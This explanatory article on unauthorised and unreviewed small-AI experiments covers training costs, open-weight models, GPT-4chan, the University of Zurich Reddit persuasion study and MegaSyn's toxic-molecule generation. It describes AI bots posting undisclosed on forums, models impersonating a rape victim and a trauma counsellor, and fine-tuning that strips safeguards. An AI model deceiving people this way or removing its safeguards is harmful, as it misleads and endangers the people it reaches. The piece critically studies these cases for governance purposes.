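# Unauthorised and unreviewed construction of small AI systems for experiments

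## What makes an AI experiment unauthorised, and who can authorise one

Most AI systems in everyday use are language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text until they can answer questions, write code and operate other software. A handful of companies build the largest ones. University groups, hobbyists and small company teams also build models or modify other people's published models, usually to test an idea or to see how a system behaves under conditions no commercial product would meet. These researchers often need no permission from anyone outside the project. In most countries, someone who rents a few processors and starts from freely published material can train a capable model without applying to anyone.

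Authorisation is permission from someone entitled to refuse it. A colleague who thinks the plan is fine has not authorised it, because they had no power to stop it. Four parties can have that power over an AI experiment: the owner of the model, the data or the computers; the researcher's employer or university; an ethics review board; and the state.

### What each party can refuse

Owners differ in what they let others do with a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, records the terms of access for each model in its capabilities data. Anyone may download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and use it without restriction. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, publishes Kimi K2 Thinking for download too, but under a licence that restricts its use. OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5 itself, and customers pay to use it through an interface. If a customer breaks the terms of a hosted model, the company can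 stop the experiment the same day by closing the account. Once a company has published a model for download, it can only go to court over the licence or copyright, and users still have their copies.

Data and computers have owners as well. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that a Tsinghua University group trained on a small budget and released under a permissive licence. The group warned that parts of the training data carry other licences, some of which may not be permissive. An investment firm provided computing that helped the group go from 24 processors to 96. Such a lender can in effect veto a training run partway through by asking for its machines back.

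An employer or university can withhold staff time, money and accounts on the computing cluster, and it can discipline, dismiss or expel people. It has these powers only over its own staff and students, though, and small AI projects often involve neither. Independent researchers, for example, have no dean or manager to ask for permission. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a Tamil and English model that began as one man's personal project. Two volunteers, both independent researchers, joined him in June 2026.

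Ethics review boards exist to protect the people researchers study. In the United States the board is called an institutional review board, and the federal rule behind it covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, though many universities apply it more widely. A board can reject a study, demand changes or suspend one that is already running. Its sanctions depend mostly on others, such as a university that bars the use of the data, a journal that refuses the paper or a funder that withholds money. A board has no authority over a model as such, so it has nothing to approve in a project that trains on published books and involves no conversations with people. In October 2026 Agaram came closer to the kind of research boards review, when the team opened a chat model to the public for four days and stored 534 turns of conversation from visitors who had ticked a consent box. A university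 group that wanted to study such conversations would normally have to ask its board first.

The state can forbid an activity or require a licence for it, and only the state can prosecute. Laws on computer intrusion, fraud and personal data apply whether or not a model is involved. Laws written for AI mostly do not apply to small projects, often because their duties begin at an amount of computation that small projects never reach. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge dissertation, points out that under the European Union's AI Act, the company or individual who made a model below the Act's computation threshold decides whether it is safe to release, unless a scientific panel steps in.

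Permission from one of these parties does not replace permission from another. Renting processors from a cloud company does not give a customer permission to use the data it loads onto them, and a review board's approval of a survey does not license the use of the model that writes the questions.

### A broken rule, an exceeded approval, or no rule

Newspapers and critics tend to call any experiment that alarms them "unauthorised". The word covers quite different kinds of conduct, and three invented examples can show how they differ.

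Sometimes the researcher breaks a rule, as when a student trains a chatbot on a newspaper archive whose licence forbids machine learning. Sometimes the researcher exceeds an approval, as when a hospital team cleared to test a scheduling program on copied records connects it to the live system. Sometimes no rule applies, as when a retired engineer uses her own computer to train a model to write persuasive letters, using letters long out of copyright, and shows it to nobody.

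An experiment is unauthorised if it breaks a rule or exceeds an approval. The engineer's experiment is only unreviewed, because nobody outside the project had to examine it and so she didn't override a refusal. We can't tell from either label whether the work was dangerous, since the student's chatbot may be harmless and the engineer's model might be very good at fraud.

The distinction matters because each case calls for a different response. If somebody broke a rule, the remaining questions are who should have noticed and whether the penalty is large enough to deter the next person. If somebody exceeded an approval, the approval may be partly to blame when it was so vague that nobody could tell what it allowed. If no rule covered the experiment, stricter enforcement would not help. Somebody would have to write a new rule, which would also apply to every harmless project of the same description.

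### How a developer builds a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to calculate. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and runs text through the program in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The program predicts each next token, compares its prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of tokens, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and patterns of reasoning. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it.

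Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a new, much smaller dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Kumaresan and colleagues pretrained Agaram on 50 billion tokens with eight H100 processors, a type made for data centres, but their first general round of fine-tuning, on 134,428 conversations, needed only one processor. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that make a model decline dangerous requests, because they are stored in the same weights as everything else. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report by the think tank CFG, describes how anyone who holds the weights can do this at little cost. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident.

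Only someone with a model's weights can experiment on it freely, which is why access to weights is central to the argument about small systems. Luo and colleagues distinguish closed models, which the public can use only through a hosted service, from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of open-recipe models also publish the training code and a data mixture that others can rebuild. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. CFG adds that the industry has no common standard for deciding when to publish, so one company may freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

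An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that acts in several steps towards a goal. Even very small models can now handle basic tool use. In a development test of 25 prompts, Agaram picked the expected tool every time and filled in exactly the right details in 16 cases. Agents complicate permission because an approval binds the people who received it, and they may not foresee each step the agent takes. Researchers therefore rely on containment, the technical and organisational measures that keep an experimental system, its copies and its effects inside the experiment.

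Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A simple approximation gives it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes roughly twice as many, or four. For Puro-2B, with about 2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the product is 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI uses the same factor to estimate the compute of models from their published sizes. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula includes only the parameters used. For example,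 a model from the Indian developer Sarvam has 30 billion parameters but activates 2.4 billion at a time.

What counts as a small system depends on the year. Kembery defines it in relative terms, as a model small enough to fall below the thresholds that governments set for the largest developers and cheap enough that far more people can make, run and fine-tune it.

### What a small model costs

Small language models now cost very little to train. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote in a note quoted by Willison (2026) that he could now beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests by renting eight H100s for about three hours, at a cost of some $73. The cost has therefore fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 each year. A few days later, the public leaderboard of his project, nanochat, listed a run of 2.76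 hours. The resulting model is not yet useful, however, and a guide to the project on Mintlify, a documentation site, compares it with a "kindergartener".

A model that can do some useful work can be trained for thousands of dollars. Luo and colleagues put the compute for Puro-2B at under $6,900, and on 15 tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge it came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By their estimates, Llama 3.2 3B, a comparable model from Meta, took over $1.5 million of compute to train, and reproducing SmolLM3-3B, whose recipe is public, would cost $719,000. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) independently puts a typical training run, for a model of 2.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, at about 2,200 hours of H100 time, which comes to $6,600 at the $3 an hour that Karpathy's figures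 imply.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agaram 2.5B (Kumaresan and colleagues) | 2.53 billion | 50 billion | 7.6 × 10²⁰ | about $13,900, including an earlier model |
| Test model (*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*) | 2.7 billion | 100 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | about $6,600 at $3 per H100 hour |
| Puro-2B (Luo and colleagues) | about 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²² | under $6,900 |
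| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's speculative estimate) | unpublished | unpublished | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | unpublished |

The Tsinghua group got ten times as much compute as the 2.7-billion-parameter run for about the same money. It used RTX 5090s, consumer graphics cards that it counted at about 31 cents an hour. By the formula, an hour on one of these cards did roughly as much training as an hour on an H100. A regulator who watched only data-centre chips would therefore have missed the largest of the three small runs in the table. If Epoch AI's guess is right, GPT-5 took almost 4,000 times as much compute as Puro-2B.

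These prices are incomplete. The Puro-2B figure is based on hours of active training and a rental rate, and excludes salaries. The Agaram total excludes electricity, the computers the team already owned and the three people's time, which was worth far more than the money spent. The first author began collecting data in December 2025, and the final model was ready in late October 2026. On the earlier Agaram model, the team lost about three weeks to failed attempts on rented machines. Later, a machine shut itself down before anyone had copied the final weights, and the team had to repeat the last 4,221 steps. Its makers acknowledge that the finished chat model was still weak on facts and did not reliably refuse harmful requests. They needed nobody else's agreement to publish its weights, which they released under a licence that lets anyone use them.

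Few experimenters need to train a model from scratch. *OLMo 2 32B*, an announcement from the non-profit institute Ai2, describes a family of fully open models with up to 32 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Puro-2B. A single H100 server is enough to fine-tune any of them. A server with eight H100s rents for about $24 an hour at Karpathy's rate.

### How far the free models trail

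The cost of fine-tuning matters more when the starting model is better, and the best open-weight models are now months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

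Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its method is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up when the closed model's advantage is within statistical error. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI also suspects that its figure is too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis that compared public and private tests, concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A fair estimate is between three and perhaps eight months, depending on the task and on how much one trusts public tests.

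Governments worry most here about skill at attacking and defending computer systems, where open-weight models seem to lag closed ones by a little longer. The British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model of June 2026, compared with six to ten in earlier internal tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3. It also lists a result from late October in which GLM-5.3, despite this lag, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

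None of these leading models is a small system. The largest open-weight models need more hardware than almost any individual or university group has. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a report on a survey by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, gives the size of Kimi K3 as about 1.56 terabytes and mentions a configuration of 64 or more processors to serve it. Anyone may experiment on Kimi K3, but most people would have to rent the hardware. In Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best performance by a year or less.

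### Why capability spreads

The proliferation argument offers a general explanation of these trends, which is that a capability spreads as the computation needed for it falls. Heim and Pilz state it most clearly in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Training gets cheaper as hardware and methods improve. Better hardware doubled the computation that a dollar buys about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better methods halved the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy on one standard image recognition task every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training a model to that accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

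Falling costs have two effects. Under what Heim and Pilz call the access effect, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more groups can reach it, even if the company that reached it first never shares its model. Under the performance effect, a given sum of money buys a better model over time. The largest developers benefit from this as much as anyone, and because they spend the most, they usually reach each new capability first. By the time a small company can reproduce a dangerous capability, the largest developers probably have more dangerous ones.

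In Heim and Pilz's simple model, where budgets stay constant and everyone has the same methods, a group with a thousandth of the leader's budget must wait until the cost has fallen a thousandfold. If the cost falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, as in the GPT-2 example, that takes about seven and a half years. Kembery cites a faster estimate, from the Center for a New American Security, of a thousandfold in five years. Either wait is much longer than the short window that Heim and Pilz expect before "many lower-resource groups" catch up, at least if those groups train from scratch. Some large developers shorten the wait to months by giving their weights away. Heim and Pilz mention this as a complication of their model, and for small experiments it is probably the main way to catch up. Another way is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers.

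The argument supports close oversight of the largest developers, since they meet the worst risks first, but Heim and Pilz claim only that such oversight works "at least for a time". It gives governments warning and time to prepare defences, but does little about how small groups use capabilities that have already become common. Heim and Pilz also note an exception in a footnote, which is that some dangerous capabilities never needed a large model. A specialised program that predicts how a virus's proteins interact with its host could help someone develop a biological weapon, and may take very little computation to train. In such a field, a small laboratory could be the first to develop a dangerous capability, with no warning from a larger developer.

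## Two experiments on public forums: GPT-4chan and the University of Zurich study

GPT-4chan was a language model that one man trained on forum posts in 2022. It could do nothing that larger models of the time could not, but it caused a dispute because he let it post on a public forum without telling anyone there and then released its weights publicly. In late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began sending AI-written comments to people who did not know their source. Unlike GPT-4chan's maker, they had first had their plan reviewed by an ethics committee.

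### A model trained on 4chan

Yannic Kilcher makes YouTube videos that explain AI research. To make GPT-4chan, he fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are common. He used a dataset of posts that someone else had already published. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, gives its size as 134.5 million posts from about three and a half years. According to Andrey Kurenkov's account in the online AI magazine The Gradient (2022), the work took roughly three months, and Kilcher at first meant to write a paper on whether the forum's users could tell his bots from people, but made a video instead.

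Kilcher started with one bot and then added nine. Over two 24-hour periods, the ten bots wrote about 30,000 posts, a tenth of everything on the board. Users soon noticed a poster, apparently in the Seychelles, who turned up in every thread. Some suspected a government agent or a team, while others insisted the poster was human because the replies followed the conversation. Empty posts gave the bots away. Real users often post a picture with no text, and the model had learned to imitate them, but the bots could not attach pictures. After Kilcher switched the bots off, users went on accusing each other of being bots.

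The video appeared on 3 June 2022. At the same time, Kilcher published the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He also released code for running the model on a server and a page where anyone could try it. He withheld the code for the bots and offered the logs of their conversations only to researchers who wrote to him. The model's documentation warned that it would very likely produce hate speech, and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits on the scope and length of the deployment.

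Critics alerted Hugging Face the same day. By 7 June its engineers had quickly released a first version of a "gate" that restricted who could download the model, and soon afterwards the company disabled access altogether. The Gradient reports that by then users had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and several had put copies elsewhere.

### The quarrel over the release

Kilcher called the project a prank. He said that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language, and that his bots had only puzzled them. He repeatedly asked his critics to name one concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused and that an older model, or even a simple script, could not have. On the published weights, he said that most websites require a login, which would defeat his method of automatic posting, and that he had not released the code for that method.

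Kurenkov replied in The Gradient that a lack of documented harm a few days after a release proves very little. The model was already trained and the server code written, so most of the work was done for anyone who could program but knew no AI. Kilcher was right that anyone able to fine-tune GPT-J could have made the same model, since GPT-J and the data were both public. But his release mainly helped people who could not fine-tune a model themselves, and they were the least likely to want it for research.

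Kilcher also claimed a scientific result. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. But all three models do worse than chance on the multiple-choice part of the test, because they tend to choose the misconceptions. Fine-tuning that only made a model forget some of what it had learned would therefore raise its score towards chance, and Kurenkov thought this was the most likely explanation. Kilcher later said that he meant to expose a weakness in the test. That would be a useful finding, but he could have reported it without releasing the model. Kurenkov lists four earlier papers in which researchers used models to generate hate speech to improve detection software, and none of those groups released a model trained to generate it.

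Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, saw nothing wrong with training a model on 4chan and testing how it behaves. She objected to letting anyone use it, and even more strongly to letting bots post with it. In tweets that Mellor quotes, she called the posting an experiment on humans "without informing users, without consent or oversight", on a forum whose readers included many minors and members of the groups the bots insulted. She wrote that no ethics board would have approved it.

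On 21 June Percy Liang, a computer scientist, and Rob Reich, a political philosopher, both at Stanford, circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it. Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google, objected to a public condemnation of one person. His objection has some merit, whatever one thinks of the bots, because a petition gives the accused no hearing and its only penalty is disgrace. Kilcher also could not have looked up the rule he was supposed to have broken. A month earlier, two Stanford institutes had called on researchers to develop norms for releasing models, which suggests that they did not think the field had any. The signatories could answer that most professional norms begin with open criticism of a bad case. But public criticism can also expose the critic to abuse. After her exchange with Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner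 received a stream of transphobic and other hateful messages, which he condemned.

### A hosting platform as the regulator

Nobody had the authority to stop Kilcher from training the model. GPT-J's licence permits modification, the dataset was public, and he was making a video for his own channel, so no university committee had any say. It is less clear whether anyone had the authority to stop the bots from posting. By Kilcher's account, 4chan blocked him at some point, so the forum's owner evidently objected, but the bots had already been posting there. Hugging Face could not stop him from making the model, but it could decline to distribute it.

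Lewis Tunstall, who works at Hugging Face, wrote that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, when the gate was not ready, and that in hindsight "we probably should have asked him to delay". Kilcher had not asked the company about the bots. Clem Delangue, the chief executive, called their posting "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said that the company would probably have tried to discourage it.

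Hugging Face then acted much like a regulator, but without the backing of a law or a court. Within days, it received complaints, imposed a restriction, found it insufficient and imposed a ban. Few public authorities could have acted as quickly. However, the company was making up its policy as it went. Under the notice on the disabled page, deliberately generating harmful content on websites that prohibit bots counts as misuse. The company enforced this rule about how people use a model by withdrawing the model from everyone, including researchers who wanted to study hate speech.

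Disabling the page did not remove the copies that users already had, and anyone could still repeat the fine-tuning. The ban made GPT-4chan harder to find, which probably kept it from many casual users. Refusing access could have hindered determined users only before 3 June, when Hugging Face had neither an access gate nor a policy on which to base one.

### An experiment in persuasion on Reddit

The Zurich researchers chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. A member posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta", which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

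Between November 2024 and March 2025 the researchers, who have never publicly given their names, used accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people to answer posts there. Their draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains that they wanted a real forum because earlier studies of AI persuasion had mostly used paid participants who knew they were being observed. Such participants may be easier or harder to persuade than a stranger in the middle of an argument.

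The procedure was largely automatic. A model first discarded posts that required knowledge of recent events. The program assigned each remaining post at random to one of three groups and generated 16 candidate replies. Another model compared the replies in pairs, eliminating one from each pair, until one was left. A researcher checked the remaining reply, and an account posted it after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours so that it would not look machine-written.

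In the "generic" group, the models were given only the post. In the "personalised" group, they were also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. For the third group, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on comments that had won a delta.

| Group | Models | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
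|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | the same three | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | GPT-4o, fine-tuned for the study | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | none | 3% | 2–3% |

The evidence for the main claim, that AI persuaded people three to six times as often as human commenters did, is weaker than the figure suggests. The accounts answered 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that someone later deleted and analysed only 478. If people who had lost an argument were more or less likely to delete their posts, the percentages would be skewed. With 478 posts split about evenly among the groups, the best group won fewer than 30 deltas. The moderators added that the researchers had mixed several models, which makes it hard to say what produced the effect. The gap between 3% and 17% is still too wide to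 be chance, so the draft does support the modest conclusion that ordinary commercial models argued better than most people on this forum.

The comparison among the three AI groups matters more for a study of permission. Models that guessed people's personal details were not measurably more persuasive than models that only read the post. The researchers' specially built model was the least persuasive, at about half the rate of models that anyone could rent or download, so a reviewer who worried only about the new model would have overlooked the more persuasive ones.

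The Decoder, a news site, puts the total at 1,783 comments, so the accounts must have commented more than once in many threads. The study's main safeguard was a researcher who checked each comment for harmful content before it was posted. That researcher let through comments in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The draft notes that no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI was involved. Reddit, however, said it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

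### What the committee saw, and what it advised

The Ethics Committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024 as part of a larger project. The university told Retraction Watch (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025) that the project consisted of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debates about values. Another university statement, in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, mentions chatbots in "online forums and subreddits", so the committee knew roughly where the bots would go. According to a different report in the same archive, the board first heard of the study only in the month before the scandal. The April 2024 date is more likely, because it comes from the university's more detailed statement and fits the approval number that the researchers quoted, 24.04.01.

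The committee considered the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers informed nobody until they had collected the data, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. In their message to the moderators, they admitted breaking the rule and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify "disobeying the rules".

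Both the draft and the message nevertheless describe the study as approved. The word is misleading because the committee can warn researchers but cannot refuse a project. The university says that the committee's opinions are recommendations without legal force and that the researchers alone are responsible for carrying out a project.

The researchers also changed their plan after the review. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) say that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without first consulting the committee. The researchers pointed to a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has settled the details of each study.

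The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guide for applicants, does contain that provision. A group application can cover several studies for up to four years, including some that the team has not yet planned in detail. If the plan changes, the team must apply again only when the change turns a "no" into a "yes" on a checklist of possible risks, and the researchers themselves judge whether it does. Under the university's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), a sheet of tips, a change from "no" to "maybe" is enough to require a new application.

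An earlier edition of the form, the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist* (2022), includes a question about sensitive subjects such as sexual behaviour, drug use and political preferences. Researchers studying political polarisation would probably have ticked "yes" there from the start. If so, a later decision to infer each poster's politics would not have changed a "no" to a "yes", and the rules would not have required a new review on the basis of that question. Another question, on adverse psychological effects, could have triggered a review, but only if the researchers had expected such effects, and they considered the study low-risk.

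### Whose consent was missing

The moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They were entitled to refuse, since Reddit requires its users to follow each forum's rules as well as its own. The experiment was therefore unauthorised by Reddit's rules, whatever the university's committee had said. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator said that the accounts had also broken Reddit's own ban on deceptive impersonation. The same moderator said that the forum often helps researchers who approach it beforehand.

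The researchers' best argument is that people behave differently when they know they are talking to an AI, so telling them would have ruined the study. Ethicists accept this kind of argument in some cases. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she would have checked three conditions for a study without consent: it carries only the risks of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the expected knowledge is worth the intrusion. Participants should also be told about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data.

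Hurst thought that the invented trauma therapist alone probably took the study out of the low-risk category. She would also have asked the moderators first, as researchers who work in a school ask its administration. This would not have broken secrecy, because moderators can agree to a study and keep it from the members. Bypassing them therefore had no scientific purpose and only avoided a likely refusal.

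It is harder to say whether another method would have worked. The moderators noted that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without deceiving anyone. Such a test cannot show whether a person changes their mind in a live argument, which is what the Zurich group wanted to know. In their reply to the moderators, quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers said that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks and that the findings could help communities defend themselves against malicious users. Critics worried about a loss of trust, which would not show up in any single comment. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were debating with humans, and whether a forum for changing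 minds could work if they did not.

### The consequences in Zurich

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer and told the forum's members on 26 April. The people in the experiment therefore heard about it from the moderators, weeks after it had ended. The September 2025 edition of the committee's guide requires researchers who use deception to explain it to participants immediately after data collection.

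The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It told the moderators that the committee had no legal authority to prevent publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. They closed public access to their draft, but Retraction Watch had saved a copy and linked to it, so the findings stayed available, as GPT-4chan's weights had.

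The university also promised an investigation and a stricter review process, in which the committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. The findings of that investigation and any outcome of Reddit's demands do not seem to be public. The guide that the committee issued five months later contains no clause on AI or on consulting online communities, and it keeps the group application, under which researchers assess their own changes. The person responsible for a study still fills in the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), the form for the spring term, and then decides whether to apply. The committee may well be stricter with the applications it receives, but under its written rules researchers could still make a similar change of plan on their own judgement.

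Other researchers have tried to define when such experiments are acceptable. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the Zurich study plainly unethical, but, as their title indicates, they do not want field experiments to stop. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025, revised February 2026), compare bots on social media to medical challenge studies, which deliberately expose volunteers to a disease. Unlike the participants in those medical studies, the people on r/changemyview had not volunteered for the Zurich experiment.

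### Why review boards do not ask about the model

The Zurich committee's weakness comes from Swiss law. Under the Human Research Act, researchers must apply to the canton's ethics committee if they study human diseases or the structure and function of the human body. According to University of Zurich policy, studies of mental processes in healthy people generally fall outside the Act. An experiment on political persuasion therefore goes to the faculty's own committee, which can only advise. The guide lists a study of sugar's effect on behaviour as an example of research under the Act, so such a study faces stricter legal requirements than the Zurich experiment, in which a machine posed as a rape victim.

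Even a committee with full powers would have examined only part of what matters about an AI experiment. Review boards grew out of abuses in medical research, in which doctors harmed patients and prisoners who had not agreed to take part, and their questions reflect that history. The Zurich checklist covers participants' ability to consent and harm to their bodies, minds and reputations. The federal rule for American boards explicitly excludes from review the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. This restriction is sensible, because a board that could reject a study over what others might do with the results could block research on almost any contested subject, and its members, often psychologists or physicians, would have to predict how a technology will spread.

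A dangerous model mostly harms people who were never in the experiment. A university board could have stopped Kilcher's bots, but probably not the fine-tuning or the release of the weights. The bots stopped posting after two days, but nobody can control the copies of the weights. Even research on forum posts often proceeds without board review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of the examined papers using Reddit data mentioned a review board or anything similar.

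A board also judges a plan, and it is hard to predict from a plan how a language model will behave. Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI that posed as a therapist or an abuse victim. A committee can read a questionnaire in advance because its wording is the same for every participant, and the Zurich guide requires applicants to attach theirs. The researchers could not have attached the 1,783 comments, because the models had not yet written them. The committee could have demanded sample replies or a ban on invented biographies, but someone would first have had to anticipate the problem.

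Other kinds of committee do examine what researchers plan to build, and some governments have begun to apply similar pre-approval schemes to AI.

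## MegaSyn: a drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that uses machine learning to look for new medicines. One of its commercial programs, MegaSyn, is a generative model that produces chemical structures. In 2021 the company used it to find out whether drug-discovery software could design chemical weapons. In under six hours on the company's own server, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that met the company's threshold for predicted harm, none of which the company synthesised. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Many others were new, and the company's models predicted that they would be more toxic than the publicly known agents.

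### An invitation from a Swiss laboratory

The idea came from the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory holds a conference every two years on how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI.

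Nobody at the company had thought about misuse before. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by its chief executive, Ekins, reprints the opening page of a paper that he and three co-authors published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. On that page they call themselves "naive" about misuse. Even their work on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them worry. They had assumed that security was a problem for people who handled germs and poisons, whereas they worked mostly on computers.

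The experiment was unreviewed but authorised, since the company owned the program and its chief executive took part in the work. Nobody outside the company had to approve it. There were no human subjects for an ethics review board to protect, and although the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped to pay for the company's software, no rule attached to that money seems to have covered an experiment of this kind.

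Outsiders examined the paper before publication. The authors left out the details of their approach and showed them only to the journal's reviewers. According to Ekins, the Spiez Laboratory approved the text before the authors submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then cut more from what the authors had already censored. The process took five months and ended by accident, when the journal released the paper before telling the authors. Nobody had considered as carefully whether the company should run the experiment. Ekins now recommends that researchers weigh benefits and risks before they start, and ask whether to do the work at all.

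The authors faced no penalty. They wrote that they had "crossed a grey moral boundary" and promised to restrict access to future models. Officials mostly wanted to learn from them. In 2022 the White House and the FBI contacted Ekins, and he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, an informal club of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. In *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), King's College London, where one co-author works, called the paper a "wake-up call" for drug companies.

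### Dual-use research

Dual-use research is research that can be used for both good and harm. Nearly all useful science qualifies, so governments have tried to define a smaller class that needs special care. In 2012 the United States adopted a policy on "dual-use research of concern", and in 2014 it added a second policy that set duties for universities and other research institutions. Both covered certain kinds of experiment on 15 listed germs and biological toxins. They did not apply to MegaSyn's molecules, which were synthetic chemicals, and the company had no physical samples of them.

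A policy built on lists of germs suits software poorly, though it works for laboratories, where the danger lies in what people store. The company built MegaSyn to find medicines, and to find them well its models had to predict which molecules were toxic so that developers could avoid them. Removing that knowledge from such a program would make it worse at finding medicines. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper on reviewing risks before anyone builds a model, describes the same problem with proteins. A model that can design an antibody to attach to a virus has also learned a good deal about how the virus attaches to a cell.

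### What the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the most obviously relevant law. Its member states promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. They must also impose the same prohibitions on people and companies through their own criminal law.

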